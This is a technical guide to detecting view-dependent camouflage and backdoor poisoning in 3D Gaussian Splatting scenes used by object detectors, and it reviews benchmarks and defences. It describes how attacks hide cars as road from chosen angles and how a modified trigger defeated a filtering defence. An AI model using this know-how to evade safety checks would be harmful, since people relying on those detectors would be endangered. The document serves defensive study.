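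If a camera has a 60° field of view and takes pictures 1,920 pixels wide, each pixel covers 12 millimetres of a surface viewed straight on from 20 metres. If the surface is tilted by 60°, each pixel covers 24 millimetres. An inspector using the same camera straight on from 3 metres gets 1.8 millimetres per pixel. If the deployed software shrinks the picture to 640 pixels wide before running the detector, each pixel covers 36 millimetres straight on at 20 metres. The inspector should therefore look at pictures with the same detail as the detector's input, as well as sharper ones.

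The camera's distance also changes the angle from which it sees each part of an object. A camera above the middle of a 4.5-metre car sees both ends from about 4° off the vertical at a height of 30 metres, but from 37° at 3 metres. Each Gaussian's colour depends on the line between it and the camera, so the close view can show the false colour in the middle of the car and something nearer the normal colour at the ends. An inspector can avoid this by zooming in from the right distance instead of moving the camera closer.

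The field of view determines how much of the scene fits into the picture and how large each object looks. Turning the camera on the spot doesn't change any Gaussian's colour, because the lines between the Gaussians and the camera stay the same. An inspector who stands in a digital street and looks all round therefore sees each car from only one direction, so every object that matters to the system needs its own set of views.

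For a physical object, the inspector also has to vary the light, including any lamp mounted on the system's camera. An ordinary 3DGS file stores colours as they appeared under the original lighting, so viewing software can't show how the scene would look at night.

These choices multiply, so covering a physical car from 80 directions, at three distances and in two kinds of light, takes 480 photographs, or eight hours at one a minute. Most inspectors would not do that, so they have to concentrate on the conditions in which the system will operate. Digital scenes are much faster to search. At 30 frames a second, the 786 random views for a 5° region take 26 seconds to render. A 95% chance of hitting a 1° region requires 19,668 views, which take about 11 minutes.

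## Comparing the views and deciding what is suspicious

Rendering 786 views takes less than half a minute, but a person who spends five seconds on each needs over an hour to look through them. Software therefore has to compare the views first and pass only the oddest ones to a person. The comparison has seven steps:

1. The inspector lists the objects that matter to the system and records where each one is in 3D.
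2. For each view, the software calculates where the object should appear in the picture and whether anything blocks it.
3. Detectors process the view, and the software records the name and confidence they give at that place.
4. The software compares the colour and pattern of the same surface points in different views.
5. It scores each view by how much it disagrees with the others.
6. It keeps each object's worst score, with the direction of that view, as well as the average.
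7. A person examines the worst views.

### Matching by position

The software should match objects and surface points by their position in the scene rather than their appearance. COLMAP, a widely used program for reconstructing scenes from photographs, matches small distinctive patches between pictures and discards matches that don't fit a common geometry. If a spot on a car's bonnet looks like paint from the side and asphalt from above, such a program is unlikely to match the two. The remaining matches come from parts of the scene that look alike in both views, so a comparison based on them misses the camouflage.

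Matching by position is easy with a scene file because the inspector chose the cameras and the software can project any 3D point into every picture. For photographs of a physical object, COLMAP can usually estimate the camera positions from the surroundings, and the inspector then needs to mark the object's position only once.

The list in step 1 should combine the boxes from all views with any record of what the scene ought to contain, because an object hidden in one view would be missing from a list made from that view alone. A box in a single picture gives only the object's direction from the camera, so the software needs a second view or the file's depth values to locate the object in 3D before checking the same place from other directions.

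Step 4 works only for surfaces that both views show. A side view doesn't show a car's roof, so the inspector also needs views from an angle that shows both the roof and the side. Step 3 works even when two views have no surface in common, since a car should be recognized as a car in both.

### Scoring the disagreement

Let d(v, u) be the difference between views v and u of an object, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different. A simple score for view v is

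D(v) = median of d(v, u) over all other views u

Suppose 20 views show a car and one of them is inside the target region. Ordinary pairs differ by 0.05, and pairs that include the odd view differ by 0.60. The odd view then scores 0.60 and every other view scores 0.05. The average over all 190 pairs is only 0.105, and with 100 views and one odd view it would be 0.061, barely above the 0.05 for ordinary pairs. *Characterizing Detectability in 3DGS Poisoning* (Bui-Huynh, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) also uses the highest view score, because poisoning may affect only a few views.

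If more than half of the views show false content, the benign views get the high scores. The software still raises an alarm, but whoever investigates has to check both groups rather than assume the majority is right.

Comparing only neighbouring views can miss a wide target region. In the earlier example of a bonnet that fades from paint to asphalt, the colour channel changes by 0.2 between the side and overhead views, but by less than 0.04 between views 10° apart. The software should therefore compare views at widely separated angles as well as neighbouring ones.

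The worst score tends to rise with the number of views, even for a clean object. If each view of a clean object independently has a 1% chance of exceeding the alarm threshold, 80 views will produce at least one false alarm 55% of the time. Reducing that to 5% requires a false alarm chance of about 0.064% per view. The inspector should set the threshold using clean scenes and the same number of views as in the real check.

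Whoever reviews an alarm needs to see the odd view beside several benign views of the same object, at the resolution the detector receives. A crop of asphalt looks harmless on its own, but suspicious when the view beside it shows a car in the same place.

### Why one detector isn't enough

The check should include the system's own detector, which an attack has to fool, and at least one detector of a different design. In one scene with the road disguise that Hull and colleagues tested, YOLOv8 failed completely, but an inspector who ran only YOLOv3 would have seen little wrong.

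A second detector also helps to interpret a miss. If YOLOv8 finds nothing where YOLOv3 finds a car, the car must still be recognisable in that picture. Their disagreement isn't proof of tampering, because they also disagreed about the untouched car. YOLOv3 found it in 126 views and YOLOv8 in 50, so they disagreed in at least 76. The inspector needs to know how often the detectors disagree about clean objects from similar angles.

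Agreement among detectors doesn't prove safety, because the attack reduced detections by every detector Hull and colleagues tried. If they all miss it, the inspector has to rely on the car's recorded position.

The software also has to allow for labels that detectors commonly confuse. It should give a low disagreement score to a van labeled "car" in one view and "truck" in the next, and a high score to a stop sign whose label changes to "clock".

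### Innocent reasons for disagreement

Detectors miss untouched objects often enough that a single miss is weak evidence of tampering. In the ComplicitSplat overhead test, the six detectors together missed the untouched car in about 47% of views and, based on the published counts, the grass-textured car in at most 82%. One miss therefore multiplies the odds of tampering by at most about 1.7. For the stop sign disguised as a clock, the miss rates are about 17% and at most 66%, so one miss multiplies the odds by up to 3.8. Further misses in neighbouring views multiply the odds by less, because the pictures are nearly the same.

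An obstruction in front of the object can also cause a miss. The software can detect this by comparing the distance to the object with the distance to the nearest surface along the same line of sight. It should record the view as blocked, not as a pass, and check that the obstruction appears in other views. A lamp post between the camera and the car is visible from the side, but an attacker may have placed false Gaussians where few other cameras would record them.

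A shadow from a fixed lamp or the sun stays on the same part of the surface when the camera moves. It causes disagreement between views only if the light changed between photographs, or if the photographer or drone cast the shadow. An inspector who photographs a physical object over several hours should therefore record the time of each picture.

Glossy and mirrored surfaces look different from different directions at the same moment. A highlight can wash out part of a car's bonnet, and a shop window can show a car that is across the street. A detector may correctly find that reflected car from one angle and not from another. But the software can't treat every change on a shiny surface as harmless, because an attacker could choose a shiny surface to take advantage of that rule.

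### Telling gloss from new content

The colour of a point on a surface comes mainly from two kinds of reflected light. Diffuse light enters the material and scatters back out, and on a matt surface it looks nearly the same from every direction. Specular light bounces off the outer surface, as from a mirror, and depends strongly on the viewing direction. On ordinary paint or plastic, it has roughly the colour of whatever is reflected in the surface.

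A highlight therefore adds light to the diffuse colour, while a shadow reduces all three channels by similar proportions. The values in this example are illustrative:

| Appearance of a point on a red car | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal light | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| White highlight | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Shadow | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Grass texture | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

No combination of shadow and white highlight can raise the point's green value above its red value, because shadow keeps the paint's color channels in the same proportions and the highlight adds equally to each. The grass texture fails this test because its green value is higher than its red. The test requires channel values proportional to the amount of light, so software must first undo the brightness curve that ordinary image files use.

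The test can flag harmless surfaces. A glossy red car can look green where it reflects a tree, metals tint their reflections, and some car paints are designed to change hue with angle. The test can also miss a grey car disguised as asphalt, because the change from 0.6 to 0.4 in every channel looks just like a shadow.

In a 3DGS file, the base colour and the higher-degree coefficients each contain some of the gloss and some of any camouflage, so the inspector has to separate the two.

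Movement is a better clue than colour. A painted or stored texture stays fixed to the surface as the camera moves, whereas a reflection slides across it. Suppose a branch is 5 metres above a flat, shiny roof and the camera is 10 metres above it. The reflected branch appears to be 5 metres below the roof, so moving the camera 1 metre sideways shifts the reflection about 33 centimetres across the roof. On a curved roof, the reflection slides a different distance.

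To use this clue, the inspector takes several closely spaced views around the suspicious one and follows a distinctive mark in the pattern from view to view. Comparing two views in the same way distinguishes a car reflected in a shop window from a false image of a car on the glass. The reflected car appears behind the glass, about as far back as the real car is in front, while the false image appears at the surface.

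For a physical object, the inspector can also move a lamp or wait for the light to change. A highlight should then move or disappear, while the second picture in a lenticular print should remain. This test isn't possible with an ordinary scene file because its lighting is fixed.

The last clue is whether the change alters what the object appears to be. A highlight on a car normally leaves the windows, wheels and outline where they were. If the change replaces these with the grain of a road surface, or adds lettering that could not be a reflection of anything nearby, it needs an explanation other than gloss. An inspector should give the most attention to a change that stays attached to the surface and also alters the object's apparent identity.

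### What MEt3R and VGGT measure

Researchers have built tools to test whether AI-generated pictures could show one 3D scene. Asim, Wewer and colleagues (2025), in *MEt3R*, introduced a score for a pair of pictures that needs no camera positions. It works in four steps:

1. DUSt3R, a neural network, estimates a 3D point for each pixel of both pictures.
2. DINO, a network trained to describe image content, gives each part of a picture a list of numbers called features.
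3. The software uses the 3D points to move both sets of features into the first camera's view.
4. It compares the features wherever the two pictures overlap and averages the similarity.

The score is

MEt3R = 1 − ½ [S(1,2) + S(2,1)]

where S(1,2) and S(2,1) are the average similarities with each picture in turn as the reference. Each lies between −1 and 1, so MEt3R runs from 0 for perfect agreement to 2. Real videos score slightly above 0, which Asim and colleagues attribute to small errors in the 3D points and features.

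Asim and colleagues compare features because pixel values change too much with reflections and brightness. When they compared pixels instead, blurry generated pictures scored better than real video. Comparing features should therefore help a defender ignore ordinary gloss but notice when a car looks like road from some angles, although Asim and colleagues didn't test the score on camouflage.

Averaging over the shared area can hide a change in a single object. If a car fills 5% of that area and its feature similarity falls from 0.95 to 0.35, the score for the whole picture rises by only 0.03. An inspector should therefore calculate a separate score for each object. Asim and colleagues mostly compared consecutive frames, which overlap well, but this could miss a disguise that fades in slowly because it changes little from one frame to the next.

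*VGGT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that takes one to hundreds of pictures and estimates the cameras, the distance to each pixel, the 3D points and the movement of chosen points between pictures. It processes many scenes in less than a second. It also estimates its own uncertainty but gives no consistency score. To get one, a defender has to project the 3D points back into the pictures and measure how well they match.

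VGGT is less suitable as a check because it can produce a scene from little evidence. Wang and colleagues show it inferring depth from an oil painting and reconstructing a scene from two pictures that don't overlap. Those are successes for reconstruction, but a check needs to report when evidence is missing.

Paul, Kaushik and Yuille (2026), in *Can These Views Be One Scene?*, tested this weakness. They made sets of 3 to 21 pictures from real scenes and corrupted some of the sets, for example by replacing one picture with a view of another scene or by using pure noise. They compared the average scores of corrupted and clean sets for each combination of five kinds of corruption and seven set sizes, 35 in all.

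MEt3R gave the corrupted sets the worse score in only 23% of comparisons, less than half the rate expected from guessing. When the corrupted set contained one foreign picture, MEt3R scored it worse at one of the seven set sizes. The best variant, which used the distribution of the differences instead of just their average, scored the corrupted sets worse in 71% of comparisons overall, and at four of the seven sizes when there was one foreign picture. This variant still rated pure noise as more consistent than real scenes at every size.

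The 23% figure may make the original tool look somewhat worse than it is. Paul and colleagues describe MEt3R as using features from DINOv2, a later network, but Asim and colleagues had preferred the original DINO because it separated consistent from inconsistent pictures more clearly. Different features wouldn't solve the larger problem, which is that DUSt3R, VGGT and two similar networks all produced dense 3D shapes from unrelated pictures and from noise. In randomly mixed sets, about 89% of picture pairs came from different scenes and shouldn't have overlapped, yet DUSt3R reported no overlap for only 26% of pairs.

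Han, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Outlier View Rejection in Visual Geometry Grounded Transformers*, found that the features in VGGT's last layer clearly separate relevant pictures from unrelated ones, although the network still reconstructs both. They used this difference to remove the unrelated pictures and run VGGT again. When Paul and colleagues adapted the method, it helped with sets that mixed several scenes but did no better than plain VGGT when a set contained a single unrelated picture. A tampered overhead view would probably be even harder to reject, because the street around the car is correct.

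COLMAP fails more visibly. If it can't find enough matching geometry, it rejects matches or leaves out whole pictures. Paul and colleagues turned this into a score:

score = (share of pixels with a depth) × (agreement between two depth estimates) × (coverage / 360°)

Coverage is 360° minus the largest horizontal gap between neighbouring cameras. If 60% of pixels have a depth, the agreement is 0.8 and the cameras cover 90°, the score is 0.12. In one study, 11 participants compared videos from eight methods of generating new views. On the main set of scenes, with nine input pictures, the rank correlation between this score and their judgements of 3D consistency was 0.98, compared with 0.24 for MEt3R.

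Paul and colleagues note that COLMAP has trouble with surfaces that are shiny or have little texture, which describes most car bodies. COLMAP can also correctly estimate the camera position for a tampered picture by using the buildings and road markings around the car. A defender should therefore look for missing or conflicting depth on the object itself, not only for pictures that COLMAP rejects.

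*MVGBench* (2025) tests consistency by fitting two separate 3DGS scenes to different subsets of the pictures and comparing their shape and texture. If both subsets contain tampered overhead pictures, both scenes can contain the same false roof. Keeping the overhead pictures out of one subset avoids this, but the scene fitted to that subset may then look poor from overhead even without tampering.

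There is little evidence that these tools detect poisoned scenes. Bui-Huynh and colleagues applied MEt3R and a VGGT-based check to pictures from scenes poisoned with the StealthAttack method. The AUROC, which is the probability that a poisoned scene gets a more suspicious score than a clean one, was 0.578 for MEt3R and 0.520 for the VGGT-based check. Guessing would give 0.5.

### A scene file always agrees with itself

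Even a perfect test of 3D consistency can't clear a scene file, because every picture rendered from the file comes from one 3D scene by construction. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTSPLAT*, proved a version of this in August 2026. They choose a format, including its SH degree, and a fixed list of viewpoints. They then define M as the collection of all sets of pictures that scenes in this format can produce from those viewpoints. A defence based purely on consistency replaces the pictures it receives, Y, with the closest member of M:

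D(Y) = the Z in M with the smallest distance ‖Z − Y‖

If Y came from a scene in that format, Y is already in M. The set of pictures in M closest to Y is therefore Y itself, so D(Y) = Y and the defence changes nothing.

For a single surface point viewed from two directions, M contains only equal pairs such as (0.6, 0.6) if the format allows one colour per point and nothing blocks the view. The tampered pair (0.6, 0.4) isn't in M, so the defence replaces it with the nearest equal pair, (0.5, 0.5). This removes the difference but doesn't restore the original paint. If the format lets colour vary with direction enough to produce (0.6, 0.4), that pair is in M and the defence leaves it unchanged. For the same reason, it doesn't change the car that looks like road from above or a clean car with a glossy bonnet.

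Gao and colleagues developed the proof for a different kind of attack, which targets a feed-forward generator, a neural network that turns a few photographs into a 3DGS scene in one pass. The attacker publishes a version of the network with a hidden rule, known as a backdoor. When the photographs contain a faint pattern, the network adds a false object to the scene or removes a real one. In the main test, the false object appeared in 96% of scenes that the attacker hadn't used in training, and it stayed in the same 3D place as the viewpoint changed.

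Gao and colleagues also trained the network on two versions of the false object that differed only in whether the object appeared in both training views or just one. The consistent object appeared in all 11 new views tested, while the inconsistent one appeared in none. The two viewing directions were only about 0.2° apart, so the network would have had to learn an extremely sharp change to reproduce the inconsistent object. They limit the result to narrow angles and low SH degrees. View-dependent content can still exist in 3DGS, and attacks that fit one scene at a time have produced it over wider angles.

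A separate experiment used the median of five views as a defence. This cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 0% when the researchers had inserted a false object into only one view. Against the consistent object, the success rate stayed at 98%. Taking the median is a stricter test than membership of M, because it favours whatever most views have in common. It could remove some view-dependent camouflage from a valid file, but it would remove gloss too. It would also keep the camouflage if three of the five views were inside the target region.

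The proof doesn't rule out comparing what the object appears to be from different angles. This comparison relies on knowledge that isn't in the file, such as that a car seen from the side should still be a car from above. Gao and colleagues state that their result doesn't cover checks that use knowledge about objects, trusted clean references or inspection of the input photographs. Name and identity comparisons can therefore expose the CLOAK car even though all its views come from one valid scene.

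Comparing views can't expose a false object that looks the same from every side, like the one Gao and colleagues insert, because the views agree. The inspector then needs trusted photographs or another record of the real place. This evidence helps most if it covers the viewing directions the system uses and comes from someone other than the file's supplier.

### Testing the check

A team should test the whole check on scenes it already knows to be clean or tampered with. The tampered scenes should include hidden and false objects, and target regions of several widths, such as 2°, 5°, 10° and 30°. The team should report a separate detection rate for each width, because a check that works well at 30° can fail completely at 5°.

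The check detects an attack only if at least one view falls inside the target region and the comparison flags that view. With 80 views on a randomly rotated grid, the chance of hitting a 5° region is about 30%. If the comparison flags 90% of the hits, the check detects about 27% of such attacks. By recording both rates, the team can see whether to add views or improve the comparison.

The clean examples should be difficult too. They should include polished cars, wet roads, windows, mirrors, objects partly behind others, and reconstructions with ordinary flaws. A check tried only on matt objects may raise more false alarms in real use than it did in testing.

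The team should set its thresholds on one group of scenes and camera positions and measure performance on another. Otherwise the thresholds may suit the particular reflections or detector errors in the first group. The final test should include new objects, heights and distances within the range the system will use.

Some of the tampered examples should come from people who know the method and try to get past it. Gao and colleagues describe a defence that filtered the frequencies of their trigger pattern out of the photographs. The filter reduced the attack's success rate to 0%, but a modified trigger brought it back to 90%. For a multi-angle check, these people should know the viewpoint rule, the detectors and the threshold, but not the random numbers that will choose the viewpoints. If the check fails once they know the detectors, its earlier success depended on keeping them secret.

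Even a test with no misses leaves some uncertainty about the miss rate. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in 100 independent trials is (1 − p)^100. This equals 5% when p is 2.95%, so the result is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. To lower this limit to 1%, the team needs 299 trials without a miss.

This limit holds only if the trials are independent, and a hundred renders of one tampered car count as little more than one trial. It also applies only to attacks like those tested.

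### How many alarms are real

If few files are tampered with, most alarms will be false even when the check is good. Suppose 1 file in 1,000 is tampered with, the check detects 95% of tampered files, and it raises a false alarm on 5% of clean ones. Among 100,000 files:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Clean | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

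Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms (1.9%) are real. At two minutes per alarm, a person would need about 170 hours to examine them all, and someone who finds nothing wrong in 98 out of 100 alarms may start to dismiss them too quickly.

Lowering the false-alarm rate helps far more than raising the detection rate. Detecting every tampered file would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 2.0%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 49%. Flagging a file only when a second check with the same error rates also flags it would raise the share to about 27% if the two checks' errors were independent, but would reduce overall detection to about 90%. Two checks that use the same renders may both react to the same reflection, so comparing the file with trusted photographs is a better second check.

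The proportion of tampered files depends on their source. If 1 file in 20 from an unknown supplier is tampered with, half of the alarms from the same check are real. An inspector should therefore treat an alarm as a reason to investigate further, and consider the file's source when deciding how thoroughly to do so.

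## Checking the scene file and its origin

A defender can check the stored Gaussians, the source photographs and the training record for tampering, as well as rendered views. Someone who downloads a scene usually has only the finished file. A customer may be able to ask for the photographs, and a company that fits its own scenes has the whole training record. Evidence about the file's origin can also show whether anyone changed it in transit.

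### How well poisoning shows at each stage

In June 2026, Bui-Huynh and colleagues published Poison-3DGS, a benchmark of 37 clean scenes and 414 altered versions of them. They ran 15 automatic tests, each of which scores how suspicious a scene is using one kind of evidence: the photographs, the geometry reconstructed from them (camera positions and a sparse cloud of points), the behaviour of the fit during training, or the final Gaussians.

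Only StealthAttack, which accounts for 120 of the altered versions, hides content visible from one chosen view. Poison-Splat adds faint noise to the photographs so that fitting the scene creates far too many Gaussians, which wastes memory and time. 3D-GSW and GuardSplat write an invisible watermark into a finished scene, normally to mark who owns it. Bui-Huynh and colleagues include watermarks because they define poisoning as any unauthorised change to the stored scene.

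For each stage, the table gives two figures for the test with the highest AUROC. The first is the AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test. The second is the false-alarm rate at 95% detection, which is the share of clean scenes the test flags when its threshold is set to flag 95% of altered scenes. Guessing would give a false-alarm rate of about 95%.

| Evidence | StealthAttack (view-dependent object) | Poison-Splat (computing cost) | 3D-GSW (watermark) | GuardSplat (watermark) |
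|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 0.768; 62% | 0.496; 89% | none | none |
| Reconstructed geometry | 0.766; 89% | 0.594; 89% | none | none |
| Training behaviour | 0.780; 78% | 0.598; 92% | none | none |
| Final Gaussians | 0.681; 95% | 0.806; 49% | 0.689; 92% | 0.488; 97% |

The watermarks leave no evidence at the first three stages because their makers add them after training.

Bui-Huynh and colleagues conclude that StealthAttack is easiest to detect in the photographs and the training behaviour, but someone who downloads the scene has access to neither. The geometry test scored almost as well, and with only 37 clean scenes, the three scores of 0.766, 0.768 and 0.780 are too close to rank. The gap between these scores and the score for the test on the final Gaussians is larger. To catch 95% of the altered scenes, that test also flagged 35 of the 37 clean ones, so an alarm at that setting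 multiplies the odds that a scene was altered by only 0.95/0.946, or 1.004.

The best figure in the table, 0.806, is for Poison-Splat. It reflects an excess of Gaussians and is not evidence that testing the finished file can detect camouflage.

Even the StealthAttack figures are somewhat inflated, because they come from picking the best test after seeing the results. The four tests that examined photographs averaged 0.645. A defender has to choose a test beforehand, and the benchmark contains no scenes from CLOAK, GaussTrap or ComplicitSplat to guide the choice.

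### With only the finished file

In the three tests of final Gaussians in Poison-3DGS, a neural network turns all the Gaussians of a scene into one list of numbers, and the score is the distance between that list and the average for clean scenes. A clean scene with unusual content can also be far from the average, which may explain many of the false alarms. A defender might do better by looking for unusual Gaussians within one scene.

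The spherical harmonics (SH) coefficients show how much each Gaussian's colour changes with direction. For one colour channel, the root-mean-square change around the average is

V = √(sum of the squared coefficients above degree 0 / 4π)

In the earlier example of a bonnet that fades from paint to asphalt, the only such coefficient is −0.41, so V is 0.41/3.54, or about 0.12. A program can calculate V for a million Gaussians almost instantly and colour each one by its value. Large values on a matt wall or road would be hard to explain.

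Large values of V on a car would not be evidence of camouflage, since reflections produce them too. A glossy bonnet that brightens towards the vertical, following 0.6 + 0.2 cos θ, has the same V as the bonnet that fades to asphalt, following 0.6 − 0.2 cos θ, because squaring the coefficients removes their signs.

The direction in which the colour changes most might separate the two cases better. On a curved glossy panel lit by a distant lamp, the direction of the brightest reflection depends on the slope of the surface, and turns by 20° where the panel tilts 10° further towards the lamp. Camouflage meant for one overhead camera should change most towards that camera, whatever the slope. This idea is untested, and it can't help on a flat roof, where a highlight from a distant lamp also has one direction throughout. An ordinary fit may also store arbitrary colours for directions that no photograph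 covered.

Changes to SH coefficients can also be too small for such statistics to detect. GuardSplat embeds its watermark only in these coefficients, and none of the three tests detected it better than guessing. Camouflage may leave a stronger trace than a watermark, because it has to change the picture a lot from at least one angle, while a watermark is meant to be invisible from every angle.

The density of Gaussians could reveal content that depends on position instead of colour. The total count is a poor guide, since a poisoned GaussTrap scene had fewer Gaussians than the clean one. Local density is more promising. StealthAttack and GaussTrap both place Gaussians in front of the attacked camera, so a dense cluster in otherwise empty space is worth inspecting.

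A related and equally untested measure is how evenly each Gaussian contributes to different views. The renderer already calculates each Gaussian's share of each pixel, so an inspector could render 80 views spread over the hemisphere and add up each Gaussian's shares. If a Gaussian contributes 0.40 to one view and 0.01 to each of the other 79, 34% of its total comes from a single view, compared with 1.25% for one that contributes evenly.

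Scenes that nobody has tampered with also contain such Gaussians, including stray floaters and parts of a car's seats that are visible through only one window. Glossy surfaces can cause false positives in density tests, because the fit can reproduce a reflection by building a faint copy of the reflected object behind the surface. The copy forms a cluster in an odd place and is visible from only some directions.

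These statistics may be most useful for deciding where to point the camera. A random search for a 5° target region takes hundreds of views, but a suspicious cluster has a known position, and a Gaussian's coefficients give the direction in which its colour changes most. The program can render a few extra views of the cluster from around that direction. False alarms matter much less when the statistics are used this way, since each one adds only a few renders.

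Han, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *GS-Checker*, tried to mark the particular Gaussians that someone had edited. Their program needs only the finished file and works in four steps:

1. It renders the scene from many viewpoints and runs SAFIRE, an existing detector of image forgeries, on each picture. SAFIRE outlines the area that looks edited.
2. It projects the centre of each Gaussian into every picture. A centre inside the outline counts as a vote for "edited" and one outside it as a vote for "authentic". A centre beyond the edge of the picture counts as an abstention. Each Gaussian gets a score from its votes, and those with a majority for "edited" become suspects.
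3. It renders the scores as pictures and adjusts them to match SAFIRE's outlines more closely.
4. After some rounds of this, it also compares the undecided Gaussians with the clear cases by position, opacity, size, rotation and SH coefficients, and moves each score towards the group that the Gaussian resembles.

The researchers tested the program on 11 scenes in which they had inserted, modified or removed objects with ordinary editing software. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is twice the overlap between the area the program marked and the area actually edited, divided by the sum of the two areas. For example, if the program marks 100 pixels, the edit covers 100, and 90 are in both, F1 is 0.90.

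| Edit | GS-Checker | Best of three simpler methods |
|---|---|---|
| Object inserted | 0.95 | 0.47 |
| Object modified | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Object removed | 0.78 | 0.49 |

Most of this success came from the pictures, since leaving out the comparison of stored attributes in step 4 lowered the overall F1 only from 0.884 to 0.879. The paper also shows one untouched scene, with a tree stump, in which the program removed SAFIRE's false markings, but one scene isn't enough to estimate a false-alarm rate.

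None of the listed edits was limited to certain viewing angles, and the majority vote is poorly suited to detecting edits that are. If the false appearance shows in 3 of 20 views and SAFIRE outlines it in all three, the vote is still 17 to 3 for "authentic". Counting votes separately for each group of directions would avoid this, but this is untested. It would probably cause more false alarms, because Han, Luo and colleagues introduced the majority vote to cancel SAFIRE's mistakes in individual pictures.

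### With the photographs as well

If the defender also has the source photographs, the simplest check is to render the file from each photograph's camera position and compare the two. This works well against tampering after the fit, as in ComplicitSplat, because an original overhead photograph still shows a car where the tampered file shows road. The check requires a photograph from inside the target region, and the comparison should cover each important object separately.

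If someone altered the photographs before the scene was fitted to them, the file will match the altered photographs, so the defender has to look for signs of editing in the photographs themselves. The most successful test of this kind in Poison-3DGS, SoftPatch+, compares small patches with others from the same scene and scores the unusual ones. Bui-Huynh and colleagues attribute its result to StealthAttack inserting one compact object into very few pictures. CLOAK alters nearly half of the pictures, so the false patches are not rare and the test may work less well.

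Anyone who has the photographs can also refit the scene with trusted software that works out its own starting points. The new fit would leave out StealthAttack's planted Gaussians and added noise, so it should remove many single-view illusions. This defence is untested, and is inferred from how poorly a single altered photograph worked without those two additions. Refitting would not remove the road texture in CLOAK, because many consistent pictures support it.

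The defender can then compare the new scene with the supplied one from many directions, including some with no photographs. Two fits differ slightly even without tampering, so it helps to run the new fit twice and see how much disagreement to expect.

### With the whole training record

A training record contains the error for each photograph, the size of each adjustment and the number of Gaussians at successive points in the fit. The most successful training test in Poison-3DGS measures how strongly each photograph moves the Gaussians and raises the suspicion score if a few of these movements are extreme.

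Bui-Huynh and colleagues attribute the test's success to the noise StealthAttack adds, which keeps the fit unstable from view to view. The test therefore seems to detect a by-product of this attack more than the hidden object itself. Training on CLOAK's pictures needs no added noise, and it is unknown whether the training record would look unusual.

Poison-Splat shows that the record can also reveal a problem that is nearly invisible in the photographs, because the number of Gaussians, the memory used or the training time rises to between two and seven times normal. GaussTrap also makes the program add Gaussians, but mainly in front of one camera. A record of which photograph prompted each addition might expose it, though this is also untested.

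A record from the supplier is only as reliable as the supplier, who could send the log of a different, clean run. The record is far more useful if the defender ran the fit, or can repeat it from the same photographs and settings and get a similar log.

### Two defences tested against ComplicitSplat

*DefenseSplat* (Qiao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tries to neutralise tampering without first detecting it. It splits each training photograph into coarse content and fine detail, filters the detail and fits the scene to the result. It targets Poison-Splat, whose noise is mostly in the fine detail. On the Mip-NeRF 360 scenes under that attack, it reduced the average number of Gaussians from 5.91 million to 2.24 million and improved the match to the true images from 25.18 to 27.32 decibels. *RemedyGS* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same threat by detecting and cleaning suspicious photographs.

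*DEGauss* (Meng, Shao and colleagues, 2025) protects a scene before anyone edits it. The owner makes small changes to the Gaussians that are meant to disrupt later editing by AI tools. The method doesn't detect tampering, and it can't help someone who receives a file that has already been tampered with.

Hull and colleagues tested both against ComplicitSplat. They had no photographs to filter, so for DefenseSplat they rendered pictures of the tampered scene, filtered those and fitted a new scene. For DEGauss, they protected the clean scene first and then attacked it. The table gives the percentage of views in which six detectors, on average, found the object. The figure in brackets is the share of the lost detection that the defence recovered:

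recovered = (after defence − tampered) / (clean − tampered)

| Scene | Clean | Tampered | DefenseSplat | DEGauss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car as grass | 52.8 | 24.8 | 13.2 (−41%) | 0.1 (−88%) |
| Car as road | 52.8 | 28.7 | 31.2 (10%) | 3.6 (−104%) |
| Stop sign as clock | 82.5 | 26.3 | 32.7 (11%) | 42.6 (29%) |
| Stop sign as ball | 82.5 | 28.8 | 46.7 (33%) | 57.1 (53%) |
| Chair as flooring | 82.4 | 10.5 | 12.8 (3%) | 13.6 (4%) |
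| Horse as zebra | 64.4 | 34.6 | 32.6 (−7%) | 42.9 (28%) |
| Overall | 70.1 | 25.6 | 28.3 (6.1%) | 26.7 (2.5%) |

The results behind the overall figure for DEGauss vary widely. DEGauss recovered some detection in four of the six cases, including more than half for the stop sign disguised as a ball, but detection of the cars fell almost to zero. The experiment doesn't show why, because Hull and colleagues give no detection rates for clean scenes after either treatment. If DEGauss makes an untampered car harder to recognise from overhead, part of the −104% is a side effect of the protection.

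Hull and colleagues wrote their own versions of both defences because they found no public code. Their DefenseSplat reduced the number of Gaussians on Tanks & Temples by 54.4%, the same as the original. Their DEGauss preserved image quality almost exactly as well as the original, but disrupted editing less on six of nine measurements. They argue that because a version is no stronger than the original, a weakened defence can't explain the attack's success. But a weaker version would make the attack look more successful, so the DEGauss figures need to be repeated with the original software. The DefenseSplat paper now links to a code repository, so that half of the test is easier to repeat.

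The figures show that defenders shouldn't rely on either method to repair camouflage. The same figures don't apply to a multi-angle check, because neither method compares views or reports that the object has changed.

### What formats, hashes and signatures prove

Scene files now have a common standard. In February, the Khronos Group's *Khronos Announces glTF Gaussian Splatting Extension* (2026) presented a release candidate for storing Gaussians in glTF, a widely used 3D file format. According to Radiance Fields' *The Khronos Group* (2026), the group ratified the extension on 3 September 2026, though compression is still at the draft stage. The extension stores each Gaussian's position, rotation, scale, opacity and SH coefficients. An earlier draft of the extension included coefficients for degrees 0 to 3, according to a document submitted to 3GPP, the standards body for mobile networks.

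A program can check that a file follows this standard, which catches missing data and impossible values but not camouflage, because a tampered scene uses the same attributes as a clean one. OGC, a standards body for geographic data, describes the SH attribute as covering both diffuse and specular colour, so colour that changes with direction is a normal part of a valid file.

A glTF viewer that doesn't recognise the extension displays a sparse point cloud coloured by a separate attribute, while the detector may receive full renders whose colours change with direction. An inspector should therefore confirm that the viewer supports the extension and the right SH degree.

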